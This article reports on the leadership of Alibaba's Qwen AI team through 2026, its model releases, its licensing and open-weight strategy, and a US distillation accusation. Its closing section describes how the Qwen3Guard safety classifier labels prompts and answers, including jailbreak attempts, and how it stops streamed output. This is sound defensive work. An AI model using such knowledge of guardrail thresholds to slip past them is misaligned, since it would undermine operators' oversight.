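# The leaders of Alibaba's Qwen model team

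## Who has led the Qwen team, and why did its leadership change in 2026?

Qwen (Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese) is the family of AI models that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, launched in April 2023. It includes language models, which write text and computer code, and models that work with images, speech and video. Anyone can download and run most of them. Lin Junyang was the Qwen team's technical lead and public face until March 2026. He reported to Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and now Alibaba's chief scientist. Liu Dayiheng has headed the Qwen language models since September 2026, after the team went half a year without a permanent leader.

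Lin left amid a dispute over how to divide the work of building a model. That work starts with pre-training, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text or other data. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of information but is awkward to use. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant or an agent (a model that uses tools and takes many steps by itself to finish a task), often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Both stages adjust the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A model has open weights if its developer publishes those numbers for download; the training data and code usually stay private. Some Qwen models are also mixtures of experts, which contain many parallel sub-networks and a small router that picks a few of them for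 each token (a word or a piece of one). Because only part of the model works at any step, it takes much less computation to run than its full size suggests.

### The people who built the team

Zhou Jingren has the longest history at the company. He joined in 2016 from Microsoft, where he was a research and development partner in big-data infrastructure, according to 杨's report for the Chinese news site DoNews, *传阿里首席科学家周靖人将离职* (2026). His early work at Alibaba was on search, recommendation and advertising. In late 2022 he became chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and head of Tongyi Lab, the AI laboratory that housed the Qwen team, according to 鞭牛士's *阿里巴巴否认周靖人将离职* (2026). In December 2025 he joined the Alibaba partnership, the company's highest decision-making group.

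Lin joined DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute, in 2019 with a first degree in English and a master's in linguistics from Peking University. He first worked on language processing for search and recommendation, then on models that combine text and images. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) names him as a key contributor to M6, a very large early model of this kind, and to OFA, which handled many image and language tasks with a single network. He also led the work on Chinese-CLIP, which matches pictures with Chinese descriptions, according to 字母榜's profile of the two Qwen leads, *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026).

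It is unclear when Lin took over Qwen. In late 2022 Alibaba moved DAMO's language and vision teams into Alibaba Cloud and created Tongyi Lab. Both 字母榜 and Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) say he became technical lead then. Cheng, in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, an English version of a report by the business publication 36Kr, also gives 2022, but says Lin succeeded the earlier technical head, Zhou Chang, after Zhou Chang had left. But Zhou Chang left later than that. He went to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2024 according to Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026), and in early 2025 according to Recode China AI. Former team members quoted by 36Kr also credit both him and Lin with pushing for open release in 2023. 老编聊科技's *林俊旸官宣Pragmatik Labs* (2026), a profile published when Lin started his own company, says he became "one of" Qwen's technical leads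 in late 2022. Most likely the two led together at first, and Lin led alone after Zhou Chang left. ByteDance put Zhou Chang in charge of visual work for its Doubao models, and Alibaba responded with an arbitration claim over a non-compete agreement.

Lin's standing rose as the models' did. In 2025, at 32, he became the youngest employee to reach P10, one of Alibaba's highest technical grades. People close to him said he thought a team leader's main duty was to recruit people better than himself. He personally posted job advertisements and argued with developers online, which made him far better known abroad than his superior.

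Liu Dayiheng was little known outside the field. He took all his degrees at Sichuan University, finishing a doctorate in 2020. As a student he worked on RikiNet, a system that searches a whole Wikipedia page for the answer to a Google user's question. It held first place for three months in Natural Questions, Google's competition for this task. Huawei then recruited him in the top pay band of its "genius youth" programme. He left for DAMO in 2021. His Hugging Face profile lists him as a member of DAMO's machine translation team and of OFA-Sys, a group that also appears on Lin's GitHub page, so the two probably knew each other's work before Qwen. According to 字母榜, Liu was responsible for pre-training for years and led development of the language models from the first generation to Qwen3.5.

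36Kr nonetheless called Liu the team's reinforcement learning lead in March 2026. According to the technology publication LatePost, as relayed by 杨 (2026) in *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人*, Liu ran pre-training during the same period and was acting head of post-training and coding. The two accounts are compatible, since post-training relies heavily on reinforcement learning and the post-training and coding teams had just lost their leaders. LatePost's account is more specific and fits the rest of his career.

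### The dispute over how to organise the work

By 2025 the Qwen team had become almost a complete laboratory within Tongyi Lab. It had its own groups for pre-training and post-training, and from the middle of that year it built an infrastructure group to run its training systems, a job that Alibaba Cloud's PAI platform had largely done before. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026), which translates the LatePost and 36Kr reports, describes how Qwen's growth led it to overlap with other Tongyi Lab teams. Qwen expanded into image and video generation, speech, and models for robots, though the lab already had a team for each (Wan for image and video, Bailing for speech, and a third for robots). At one point Qwen proposed a merger with Wan, and when the merger didn't happen, it made its own image model.

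Lin thought that pre-training, post-training and infrastructure should be kept close together, and that people working on language, images, video and code should train models jointly. Tongyi Lab instead planned to split the Qwen team by function (pre-training, post-training, visual understanding, image generation) and merge each part with its counterpart elsewhere in the lab. Everyone would have stayed under Zhou Jingren, but Lin would have managed much less.

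Lin thought that a split would slow each round of improvement and make communication harder. This is plausible, because a weakness that shows up in post-training often comes from the pre-training data, and the people who find it then need the people who can fix it. Alibaba also had a reasonable case for the change, since it was paying several teams to do overlapping work while it was short of computing power. Industry practice is too mixed to show which structure is better. ByteDance organises work on its main Doubao models by training stage, and Meta also separates pre-training from post-training, but Tencent took Lin's approach in 2025 and put model training and infrastructure under one manager.

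Alibaba executives also had commercial doubts about Qwen, according to LatePost. Some considered Qwen3.5, unveiled at the Lunar New Year, a "half-finished product", and others asked whether giving models away reduced sales of paid access. Alibaba Cloud was losing ground to ByteDance, whose models were closed. Recode China AI emphasises these pressures, and they may well explain why the company wanted tighter control. But these accounts come from unnamed insiders, and nobody has documented that Alibaba decided to reduce Lin's role because of commercial pressures.

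### Four days in March

Lin handed in his resignation on the afternoon of 3 March 2026. Eleven minutes after midnight, he wrote on X, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." He gave no reason. A day or so earlier, the team had released four small Qwen3.5 models, which Elon Musk publicly praised.

Around midday on 4 March, Tongyi Lab called an emergency meeting of all staff. Liu spoke for the Qwen members who questioned management about the planned split, the direction of the models, and resources. They asked why start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while the company's own model team was short of machines and permission to hire. Zhou Jingren acknowledged that the team's resources were tight and said the difference between outside customers and internal teams had various historical causes. He added that a broader plan was on the way but gave no details.

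Staffing figures partly support the complaint. Cheng puts the core Qwen team at slightly more than 100 people, and all of Tongyi Lab's model staff at a few hundred. ByteDance's Seed team, which does equivalent work, reportedly had close to 2,000. Several Qwen insiders also told 36Kr that limited computing capacity had long slowed their work.

Staff also asked about Zhou Hao, a researcher who had arrived in January. Zhou Hao earned a doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, spent about three years at Meta and four at Google DeepMind, and led work at DeepMind on multi-step reinforcement learning for Gemini 3.0. After a short time at Quark, another Alibaba unit, Zhou Hao moved to Tongyi Lab and reported directly to Zhou Jingren, not to Lin.

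Management responded that Qwen was growing. "This adjustment is meant to bring in more talent and provide more resources," said Jiang Fang, Alibaba's head of personnel, who admitted that the company had explained the change badly. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the meeting that Qwen was the group's first priority. Management's claim and Lin's grievance could both be true, since he could be left with a smaller part of a larger effort. Asked whether Lin might come back, Jiang replied that the company would put nobody on a pedestal, according to Recode China AI.

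Wu approved the resignation on 5 March, and Lin's last day was 7 March.

Rumours that Lin Junyang had been forced out began within hours. Smart stuff's *Lin Junyang, the leader of Alibaba's Qianwen Big Model, has stepped down* (2026) traces one source to Chen Cheng, a Qwen contributor who had worked on the release days earlier and who believed Lin had not chosen to leave. In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) repeated a claim that Alibaba had put a recruit from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen, but said he had not confirmed it. 36Kr confirmed that Lin had submitted his own resignation, and found that the role and reporting line of the recruit, Zhou Hao, were still under discussion. LatePost added that the resignation surprised the company's leaders. The evidence therefore supports a voluntary resignation at a time when Alibaba was about to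 take away much of Lin's job. Some would call that being pushed out, but no published evidence shows that he was dismissed.

Others went too, and accounts of who and when disagree in small ways:

- Yu Bowen, head of post-training, left on 4 March according to Caixin, and LatePost likewise has Yu leaving on the same day as Lin. Zhang (2026), in *Qwen AI Head Quits*, gives 2 March, which looks like a slip.
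- Hui Binyuan, who led the Qwen Code programming models, had already left in January for Meta. The confusion comes from a farewell post ("bye qwen, me too") that Hui added after Lin's, and that Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Qwen Core Team Resigns*, list among the March departures.
- Li Kaixin, a contributor to Qwen3.5 and to the vision and coding models, posted a farewell on 4 March. Recode China AI gives the name as Lin Kaixin.

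Several younger researchers reportedly handed in their notice the same day. One investor told 36Kr that if the whole group left, rebuilding could set Qwen back by six months to a year. The investor was guessing in the middle of the upheaval and assumed that people like Liu would leave, but Liu stayed.

### From Zhou Jingren to Liu Dayiheng

In a letter to staff on 5 March, Alibaba confirmed Lin's exit and announced a task force to speed up work on its models. Pan and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit*, that Wu would coordinate it with Zhou Jingren and the group technology chief, Wu Zeming. Zhou continued to run Tongyi Lab and temporarily took direct charge of Qwen. The arrangement did not last, because Alibaba then repeatedly reorganized its AI business. *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026), 正见TrueView's commentary on Zhou's changing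 position, describes the sequence of changes.

| 2026 | What Alibaba did | Who then ran the Qwen team |
|---|---|---|
| March | Formed a new business group, ATH | Zhou Jingren, as interim head |
| 8 April | Set up a group technology committee under Wu and raised the Tongyi model unit to a full division | Zhou, now the group's chief AI architect and head of that division |
| 8 June | Merged the division with another lab to form Token Foundry | Wu, directly |
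| August | Gathered its AI activities into two blocks, one for cloud and chips and one for models and applications | Wu, to whom both blocks report |

The June change mattered most for Zhou. He became Alibaba's first chief scientist, with the task of founding an AI Future Research Institute, and Token Foundry took over the team he had led since 2022. 正见TrueView describes the year as a series of promotions that each left him with less executive power, and reads the name Token Foundry as a sign that Alibaba now cares more about token sales than test scores. The first claim is hard to dispute. Zhou presented the new models alone at the company's Apsara conference in September 2025, but a year later he was not on the list of speakers. Alibaba's motive is less certain. TrueView also allows for a kinder explanation, that the company wanted to free its best scientist for long-term research and make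 its model business less dependent on any one person.

On 13 June, five days after the change, DoNews relayed a claim that Zhou had resigned. The next day, Alibaba told 陈 (2026) that the claim was pure rumour and that people were organising to spread it (*阿里巴巴回应“周靖人离职”：谣言*). On 10 September, Zhou appeared at a Shanghai technology conference as Alibaba's chief scientist, which supports the denial.

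Liu's appointment became public on 21 September, when it appeared in the programme of that year's Apsara conference and two employees spoke about it to a reporter for The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. His title, head of the Qwen large language model project within Token Foundry, is narrower on paper than what Lin had built, which included image, speech and robotics work. But when Liu spoke at the conference on 22 September, he presented plans for the whole range, from image and audio models to phones. 字母榜 describes him as steady and low-key where Lin was a public advocate, and argues that after so many reorganisations Alibaba needed someone who already knew pre-training, post-training and coding from the inside. The profile is flattering, but its point about continuity is fair, since Liu had put the team's questions to Wu in March.

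Reports of departures have continued. On 27 November a social-media account announced that Zhou Hao, who by then led post-training, had left. The Qwen team denied it the same day and said it would sue, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). It also pointed out that the article had written Zhou Hao's name as 周浩 instead of 周昊, as 凤凰网科技's *Qwen后训练负责人周浩离职？* (2026) shows. The mistake makes the account less credible. Still, the denial is supported only by the company's word, not by a later public appearance like the one that settled the question about Zhou Jingren.

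### Lin's new company

After leaving Alibaba, Lin described himself on his website as an independent researcher working on language models and agents. On 11 August he announced Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai company that aims to build "next-generation agents" for the digital and the physical world. The digital agents are for office and industrial work, while the physical ones have to perceive their surroundings, move and act, and carry out long tasks in real places. Lin had already set up a robotics team inside Qwen, which he disclosed in October 2025, according to 智东西's *林俊旸官宣AI创企语用科技！腾讯投了，做Agent* (2026). The company is named after pragmatics, the study of meaning in context, which first drew Lin to linguistics.

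Two venture capital firms, Gaorong Ventures and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), led the first investment round. According to press reports in June, they contributed $100 million each and Tencent, an Alibaba rival, contributed $20 million, at a valuation of $2 billion. Dina (2026) notes in *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* that the Shanghai Future Industries Fund, a 10-billion-yuan fund that the city government finances entirely, also invested. The company's website offered no model, demonstration or release date at the time, so investors were paying for Lin, the people around him and their judgement about where AI is going. A second round in November brought in HyT Capital, CDH Investments and the carmaker Geely, according to TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. It raised only tens of millions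 of dollars, but at a valuation of $5 billion.

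## What has the team released, and why does it give most models away?

By the time Lin resigned, Alibaba had published the weights of more than 400 Qwen models, by Cheng's count. For more than a year it had also been selling its largest models only as an online service. Alibaba still gives away small and medium-sized models because developers who adopt them may later buy services from Alibaba Cloud, and it still usually keeps the strongest model for paying customers.

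### The first generation and Qwen2

Alibaba published the first Qwen weights, for a model with 7 billion parameters (7B), in August 2023, four months after the launch. A 14B version followed in September, and 72B and 1.8B versions in December.

The team borrowed most of Qwen's design from LLaMA, Meta's open model. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include Zhou Jingren, Lin and Liu, describes the changes they made. For the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, they added common Chinese characters and words to an existing vocabulary, for a total of about 152,000 entries. A Chinese sentence then needs fewer tokens, so it takes less computation to process. They trained the 14B model on 3 trillion tokens. It scored 66.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, while Meta's Llama 2 scored 55.0 at 13B and 69.8 at 70B. The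 14B Qwen model also trailed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Qwen2, released in June 2024, came in five sizes. Four were dense models, ranging from 0.5B to 72B parameters, which use all their parameters for every token. The fifth was a mixture-of-experts model that has 57B parameters but uses only 14B for each token. The team built it from the 7B model by copying parts of that network many times, shuffling the copies and randomly resetting half of each expert's parameters, so that the experts would learn different things.

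*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also describes an attempt to train on more data. Relaxing the filter on the team's carefully selected text expanded it from 7 trillion tokens to 12 trillion, but a model trained on the larger set was not significantly better. The team used the smaller set for all the dense models except the smallest. Later generations were trained on much more data, but the team used earlier Qwen models to filter it and to write some of it.

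### Qwen2.5 and QwQ

The range became broad with Qwen2.5 in September 2024, when the team released dense models in seven sizes (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B), each as a raw pre-trained model and as a version tuned to follow instructions. Five of the seven had Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software with few conditions. The 3B model had a research licence that bars commercial use, and the 72B model had Alibaba's own Qwen licence.

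Pre-training data rose to 18 trillion tokens. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the team used Qwen2 models to score candidate texts for quality and sort them by subject. Far too much of the web's text was about online shopping, social media and entertainment, and it was often repetitive or machine-made, so the team cut it back and added more science and technology. The team also used Qwen2 models to write new training text, especially in mathematics and code.

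In post-training, the team first trained the model on more than a million example answers, then used two rounds of reinforcement learning. In the first round, the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers prepared in advance. This suited skills such as reasoning, which an automatic grader judges poorly. In the second, the model wrote several answers to each question, a separate reward model scored them, and training favoured the answers that scored higher than the others in their group. The team found the 72B model competitive with Meta's Llama 3 at 405B, which is more than five times its size.

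The same release included two mixture-of-experts models, Turbo and Plus, that Alibaba sold only as a service. Turbo could take in up to a million tokens at once, compared with about 131,000 for the best open models. So Alibaba was already withholding some of its better models in 2024, when Lin was in charge.

QwQ, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, followed that November as a 32B preview. The finished version came out in March 2025, and both were released under Apache 2.0. QwQ writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, which helps with hard mathematics and code but wastes time and money on simple questions. Users therefore had to keep two models and choose between them.

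### Qwen3: one model with two modes

Qwen3 (April 2025) combined the two. The family had six dense models, from 0.6B to 32B parameters, and two mixture-of-experts models. The larger of these, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 235B parameters, of which 22B are active for each token. Each layer has 128 experts and uses 8 of them per token. The team released all eight models under the Apache 2.0 license.

The team doubled its data again, to 36 trillion tokens, and went from 29 languages and dialects to 119. It extracted some of the extra text from PDF files with a Qwen vision model and cleaned it up with a Qwen language model. It also used Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions more tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code. Pre-training started with about 30 trillion tokens of general text, continued with 5 trillion richer in science, code and reasoning, and finished with long documents.

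The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) sets out how the two largest models, the 32B and the 235B, learned to work with and without visible reasoning:

1. The team gathered problems with checkable answers and dropped those that an older model could solve without reasoning. QwQ-32B wrote solutions to the rest. After removing wrong, repetitive or guessed solutions, the team used a small selection to teach the basic pattern of reasoning.
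2. Reinforcement learning followed, on just 3,995 hard problems. In 170 training steps the 235B model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.
3. The model then trained on a mixture of answers with reasoning and answers without. A short flag in the user's message marked which kind to give. In the quick answers, the space for reasoning was present but empty.
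4. A final round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, including tool use and obeying the flag.

The model reasons by default. If a conversation contains several flags turning reasoning on or off, the model follows the last one. A developer can also prevent reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block before the model begins to write.

The third step had a useful side effect. Having learned to answer with full reasoning and with none, the model could also answer from reasoning that stopped halfway, though the team had not trained it to. Users can therefore set a "thinking budget". When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software cuts it off and inserts a sentence telling the model to answer with what it has. The team found that larger budgets gave steadily better results. (The Qwen3 range also includes versions that have only one mode.)

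The team trained the six smaller models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It first trained each small model on answers from a large Qwen3 model. Then the small model generated its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards those of the large model. Distillation gave better results than the four-step process in a tenth of the computing time, which also explains how a lab short of machines could release so many sizes.

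Alibaba added open models for coding in July 2025 and for images and audio in September. That month it also launched Qwen3-Max, which has over a trillion parameters and closed weights. Qwen3.5 followed in February 2026, with eight open models described in *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*. Alibaba trained them on text and images together from the start of pre-training, whereas many earlier systems attached an image reader to a finished language model. It also replaced most of the standard attention layers with layers that compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary. Standard layers compare each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation on long texts. Alibaba offered a Plus version only as a service.

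### Why Alibaba gives models away

Unlike a company that only makes models, Alibaba can profit from a free model by selling the computing power to run it. Joe Tsai, the company's chairman, said in Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* that Qwen earns money because "people are training, developing and running inference for their models on our infrastructure" (inference means running a finished model).

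According to Cheng, early release brought quick feedback from outside developers, which the team used to improve the next version. Cheng adds that the wide choice of sizes let companies and universities find a model that fitted their equipment, and that some bought related services from Alibaba Cloud once they were using a model in a real product.

It is hard to tell how much Alibaba earns from giving models away. Alibaba Cloud's revenue grew 34% in the September quarter of 2025, and its AI revenue more than doubled, as it had in each of the eight previous quarters. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* credits the open models with part of the growth. But demand for AI computing was already rising, and these figures don't separate customers who came because of Qwen from those who would have come anyway. Cheng also considers the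 financial value hard to measure, and compares it with Meta's spending on Llama. When executives asked in early 2026 whether free models were reducing Alibaba's sales, there was no clear figure to show that they weren't.

In public, Qwen's leaders talk more about access. In July 2024, Zhou Jingren said that training large models was very expensive, which was a burden for most developers and smaller companies, according to Longport's *Alibaba Cloud's Zhou Jingren* (2024). A year later, he said Alibaba wanted to help companies of all sizes use AI and to stimulate the open-source community, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). At the Apsara conference in September 2026, Liu Dayiheng said that the value of AI should not belong to a few companies, that people everywhere should be able to use it and build with it, and that Qwen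 would stay open.

These reasons are compatible with the commercial one, since Alibaba needs many users before it can have many customers. The research argument is weaker. The team wrote that it had opened Qwen3 partly for reproducibility, but outsiders can't repeat the training without the training data. They can still study, modify and run the finished model.

According to 字母榜, Liu also said that Alibaba had released more than 460 open models, that Qwen models had over 3 billion downloads, and that developers had made more than 300,000 derivatives. Two years earlier the company had reported 40 million downloads. The model count is high partly because each size comes in several versions and compressed formats (Qwen2.5 alone accounted for over 100 models), and some downloads may be machines fetching the same file again. The derivatives are better evidence of adoption, because someone had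 to do some work to make each one.

### Where the openness stops: Qwen3.8

Qwen3.8, released in August 2026, shows how the company divides its range.

| Version | What anyone can download | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | The full model, including image input | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion parameters, text only | Custom licence with revenue thresholds |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125B parameters, 6B active | Alibaba's community licence |
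| Full Qwen3.8-Max, Flash and Omni-Flash | Nothing | Paid service |

The team was most generous in giving away the 27B model, which runs on a good personal computer. On the Intelligence Index, a set of tests by the research firm Artificial Analysis, it scored 52, while the Max model, nearly ninety times its size, scored 58. Flash-Next also gave developers an early look at the next generation's design, as Willison noted.

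Alibaba placed more limits on its release of the Max model. On 2 August it began selling access to the full version, which accepts image and video input and up to a million tokens. The weights it published ten days later lack these capabilities. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, their licence resembles the permissive MIT licence but adds two conditions. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit Qwen. Companies that sell access to the model, or coding assistants built on it, need a separate agreement with Alibaba once their revenue passes $50 million a year.

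That second condition follows from the business model. If another cloud company can host Qwen3.8-Max, the model gains users but Alibaba loses the sale. The licence lets small hosts compete and requires large ones to negotiate. Most users will depend on a host, because few organisations have the machines to run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

### Qwen4-Max and the supposed end of openness

Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November 2026, also has 2.4 trillion parameters in its main network but uses 71B of them for each token, down from 95B. 박 (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, explains the three changes in its design. A new form of attention selects only the relevant blocks of a long text. The path that carries information from layer to layer now has four parallel branches, with gates that control what each layer reads and writes. A further 328B parameters serve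 as a lookup table for short sequences of tokens, so the model can store more without much extra computation.

Most of the improvement is in cost. On Work360, Alibaba's own test of office tasks, the average cost per task fell from $4.43 to $1.67, partly because Qwen4-Max uses fewer tokens and partly because Alibaba cut its prices. The model is strong but does not lead overall. It came first on four of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published. It beat Claude Opus 5.5 on the coding test DeepSWE, 75.7 to 74.2, but scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 at 67.2.

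Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max. Only one earlier Max model was open, so this did not end a long tradition. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) will suggest otherwise to many readers, because its summary line contrasts the release with "earlier Qwen flagships".

| Date | Most capable models | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed |
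| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Open |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open, text only |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |

The mistake is understandable because "flagship" has meant different things. The Qwen team used the word for the 72B models of 2024 and for Qwen3-235B-A22B, all of which were open. But from January 2025 Alibaba also had a Max line above them, which it kept closed until Qwen3.8.

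Lin's exit in March 2026 does not seem to have ended the open policy, since the closed Max line started under him and Alibaba opened its largest model ever five months after he left. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* presents a moderate version of the opposing view, connecting a "shift from open to closed models" with the change of leadership and a search for revenue. Alibaba did become somewhat less open that spring. It kept Qwen3.6-Plus and a preview of Qwen3.6-Max closed, opened only the smaller 27B and 35B models of that generation, and began charging for Qwen Code, its programming tool.

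Competition explains that decision better than personnel does. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the strongest open model. By then, other Chinese labs had overtaken Qwen, which once led in open weights. This single case suggests, but doesn't prove, that Alibaba decides whether to give away each top model based on the market at the time.

Alibaba has been more consistent about opening its smaller models. Liu said in September that Qwen4-27B would come first among the open Qwen4 models, and in its launch announcement for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba promised smaller open models without giving sizes or dates. On 17 November, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, still had no Qwen4 weights. Liu had not promised to open Qwen4-Max, so whether and when Alibaba publishes the smaller models will be a better test of his promise.

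### The accusation of copying American models

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Qwen team used the same technique to make its small models, but here the teacher was allegedly a competitor's model. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

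Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Alibaba's publications can't settle the question. The team says it used its own earlier models to write training data for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which is an alternative to using US models as a source. But it has never published that data, and when it released Qwen3.8-Max it disclosed neither the training data nor the full training methods.

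## How does Qwen3Guard work, and how much safety work does the team disclose?

The Qwen team keeps its training data private, but it has described one part of its safety work in detail. Qwen3Guard, released in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, is a separate guardrail model that classifies users' prompts and assistants' answers as safe or unsafe. The surrounding software then determines whether to block the text. Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes (0.6B, 4B and 8B), and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan et al., 2025) explains how the team built it. Lin Junyang, Zhou Jingren, Liu Dayiheng and Yu Bowen are among the ten core contributors. Alibaba has disclosed much less about the safety of its flagship models.

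### Two problems with earlier guardrails

Most guardrails label content as either safe or unsafe, although the people who run AI services disagree about what to allow. Public test sets also apply different standards. WildGuard, an earlier guardrail, matched the labels in a strict test set called Aegis but flagged far too much by the standards of OpenAI's more permissive moderation set. The test sets differed more on questions than on answers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some test designers let borderline questions through because they trust the assistant to answer safely, while others prefer to block risky questions.

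The other problem is that most open guardrails can only check a finished answer. Chatbots show their text as they write it, so a user may read the harmful part before the guardrail checks it.

The team addressed the first problem by adding a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose rules apply. It addressed the second by building two versions. Generative Qwen3Guard reads a complete question or answer and writes a verdict. Stream Qwen3Guard judges each token as the assistant produces it.

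Both also classify the type of harm: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics or copyright violation. Questions have one more category, jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its instructions.

### How the team labelled the examples

The team trained the generative version on 1.19 million examples, about 41% of them questions and 59% answers. Chinese made up 27% of the data and English 22%. The team assembled it in four steps:

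1. It collected sample questions for each type of harm and had language models write more. To keep the guard from relying on superficial cues, it paired harmful questions with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake.
2. It gathered answers from people and from models. Finished assistants rarely give harmful answers, so it had a raw pre-trained model, Qwen2.5-72B, write them. It also collected the visible reasoning of QwQ, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models.
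3. Several Qwen models labelled the examples and voted, with a small set of human labels as the reference. The winning labels matched the human ones closely.
4. A Qwen translation model put the material into 15 more languages.

This produced few controversial examples, so the team looked for a way to make more. It had noticed that the mix of safe and unsafe training examples changes how tolerant a guard is. A guard trained on twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones let more borderline cases through. The team therefore split the data in half and trained two guards on the first half, using different mixes to make one strict and one loose. Both guards then judged the second half, and the team labelled the examples they disagreed on "controversial". It then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The paper is inconsistent about which mix made which guard, but the method works either way.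 Finally, the team used Qwen3-32B to correct labelling errors, which raised average scores by about half a point to one point.

So in practice, "controversial" means close to the boundary between what Qwen models classify as safe and unsafe. It doesn't measure how much people or countries disagree.

### How each version reaches a verdict

The generative version of Qwen3Guard is a Qwen3 model with further training. Its input contains the safety policy, the list of harms, the conversation and the required output format. It replies with a safety label and any categories of harm. When it checks an assistant's answer, it also reports whether the assistant refused, because a refusal is safe but often useless.

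For the streaming version, the team added two classification heads to a Qwen3 model. These small layers turn the model's internal state into probabilities for the three safety labels and for the types of harm, instead of generating text. One head classifies the user's question once it is complete, and the other classifies the answer after every token. A single odd token could cause a false alarm, so the guard flags an answer only when two tokens in a row are classified as unsafe or controversial.

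To train the second head, the team needed to know where the harm begins in each harmful answer. People rarely agree on the exact token, so the team estimated it. It cut the answer off after each token and had several models continue it many times. If the generative guard classified at least 85% of these continuations as unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate. But a model can drift into harm from a harmless opening, so the team also had Qwen3-235B classify only the text up to that token. The team treated the first token flagged by both checks as the start of the harm and gave every token after it the label of the whole answer.

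### A borderline question under two policies

Suppose a traveller asks how pickpockets distract people, and both versions label the question controversial, under non-violent crime. The question is harmless, but a thief could ask it too.

With the generative version, a service with a strict policy treats "controversial" as unsafe and blocks the question. A service with a loose policy passes the question to the assistant, and the guard checks the answer once it is complete. If the answer explains common tricks and how to protect a bag, the guard will probably label it safe and not a refusal, and the service will show it to the traveller.

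The streaming version judges the question as soon as the traveller finishes typing, and the strict service again blocks it. Under the loose policy, the assistant starts to answer and the traveller sees the words immediately. If the answer begins to explain how to steal and Qwen3Guard rates two consecutive tokens unsafe, the service can stop it. If Qwen3Guard rates them only controversial, the loose policy lets the answer continue.

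The choice of policy sits in the surrounding software. An operator can change it without retraining the guard.

### How accurate it is

The team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A guard that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, which lowers its F1 score. The table gives Zhao and colleagues' average F1 scores, out of 100, for the 8B models, alongside the best average among the older guardrails they tested.

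| Test | Best older guardrail | Generative 8B | Streaming 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 87.0 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| English answers | 79.9 | 83.9 | 81.1 |
| Chinese questions | 68.4 | 85.1 | 84.4 |
| Chinese answers | 63.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 |
| Multilingual questions | 80.9 | 85.0 | 82.7 |
| Multilingual answers | 74.0 | 77.6 | 75.8 |

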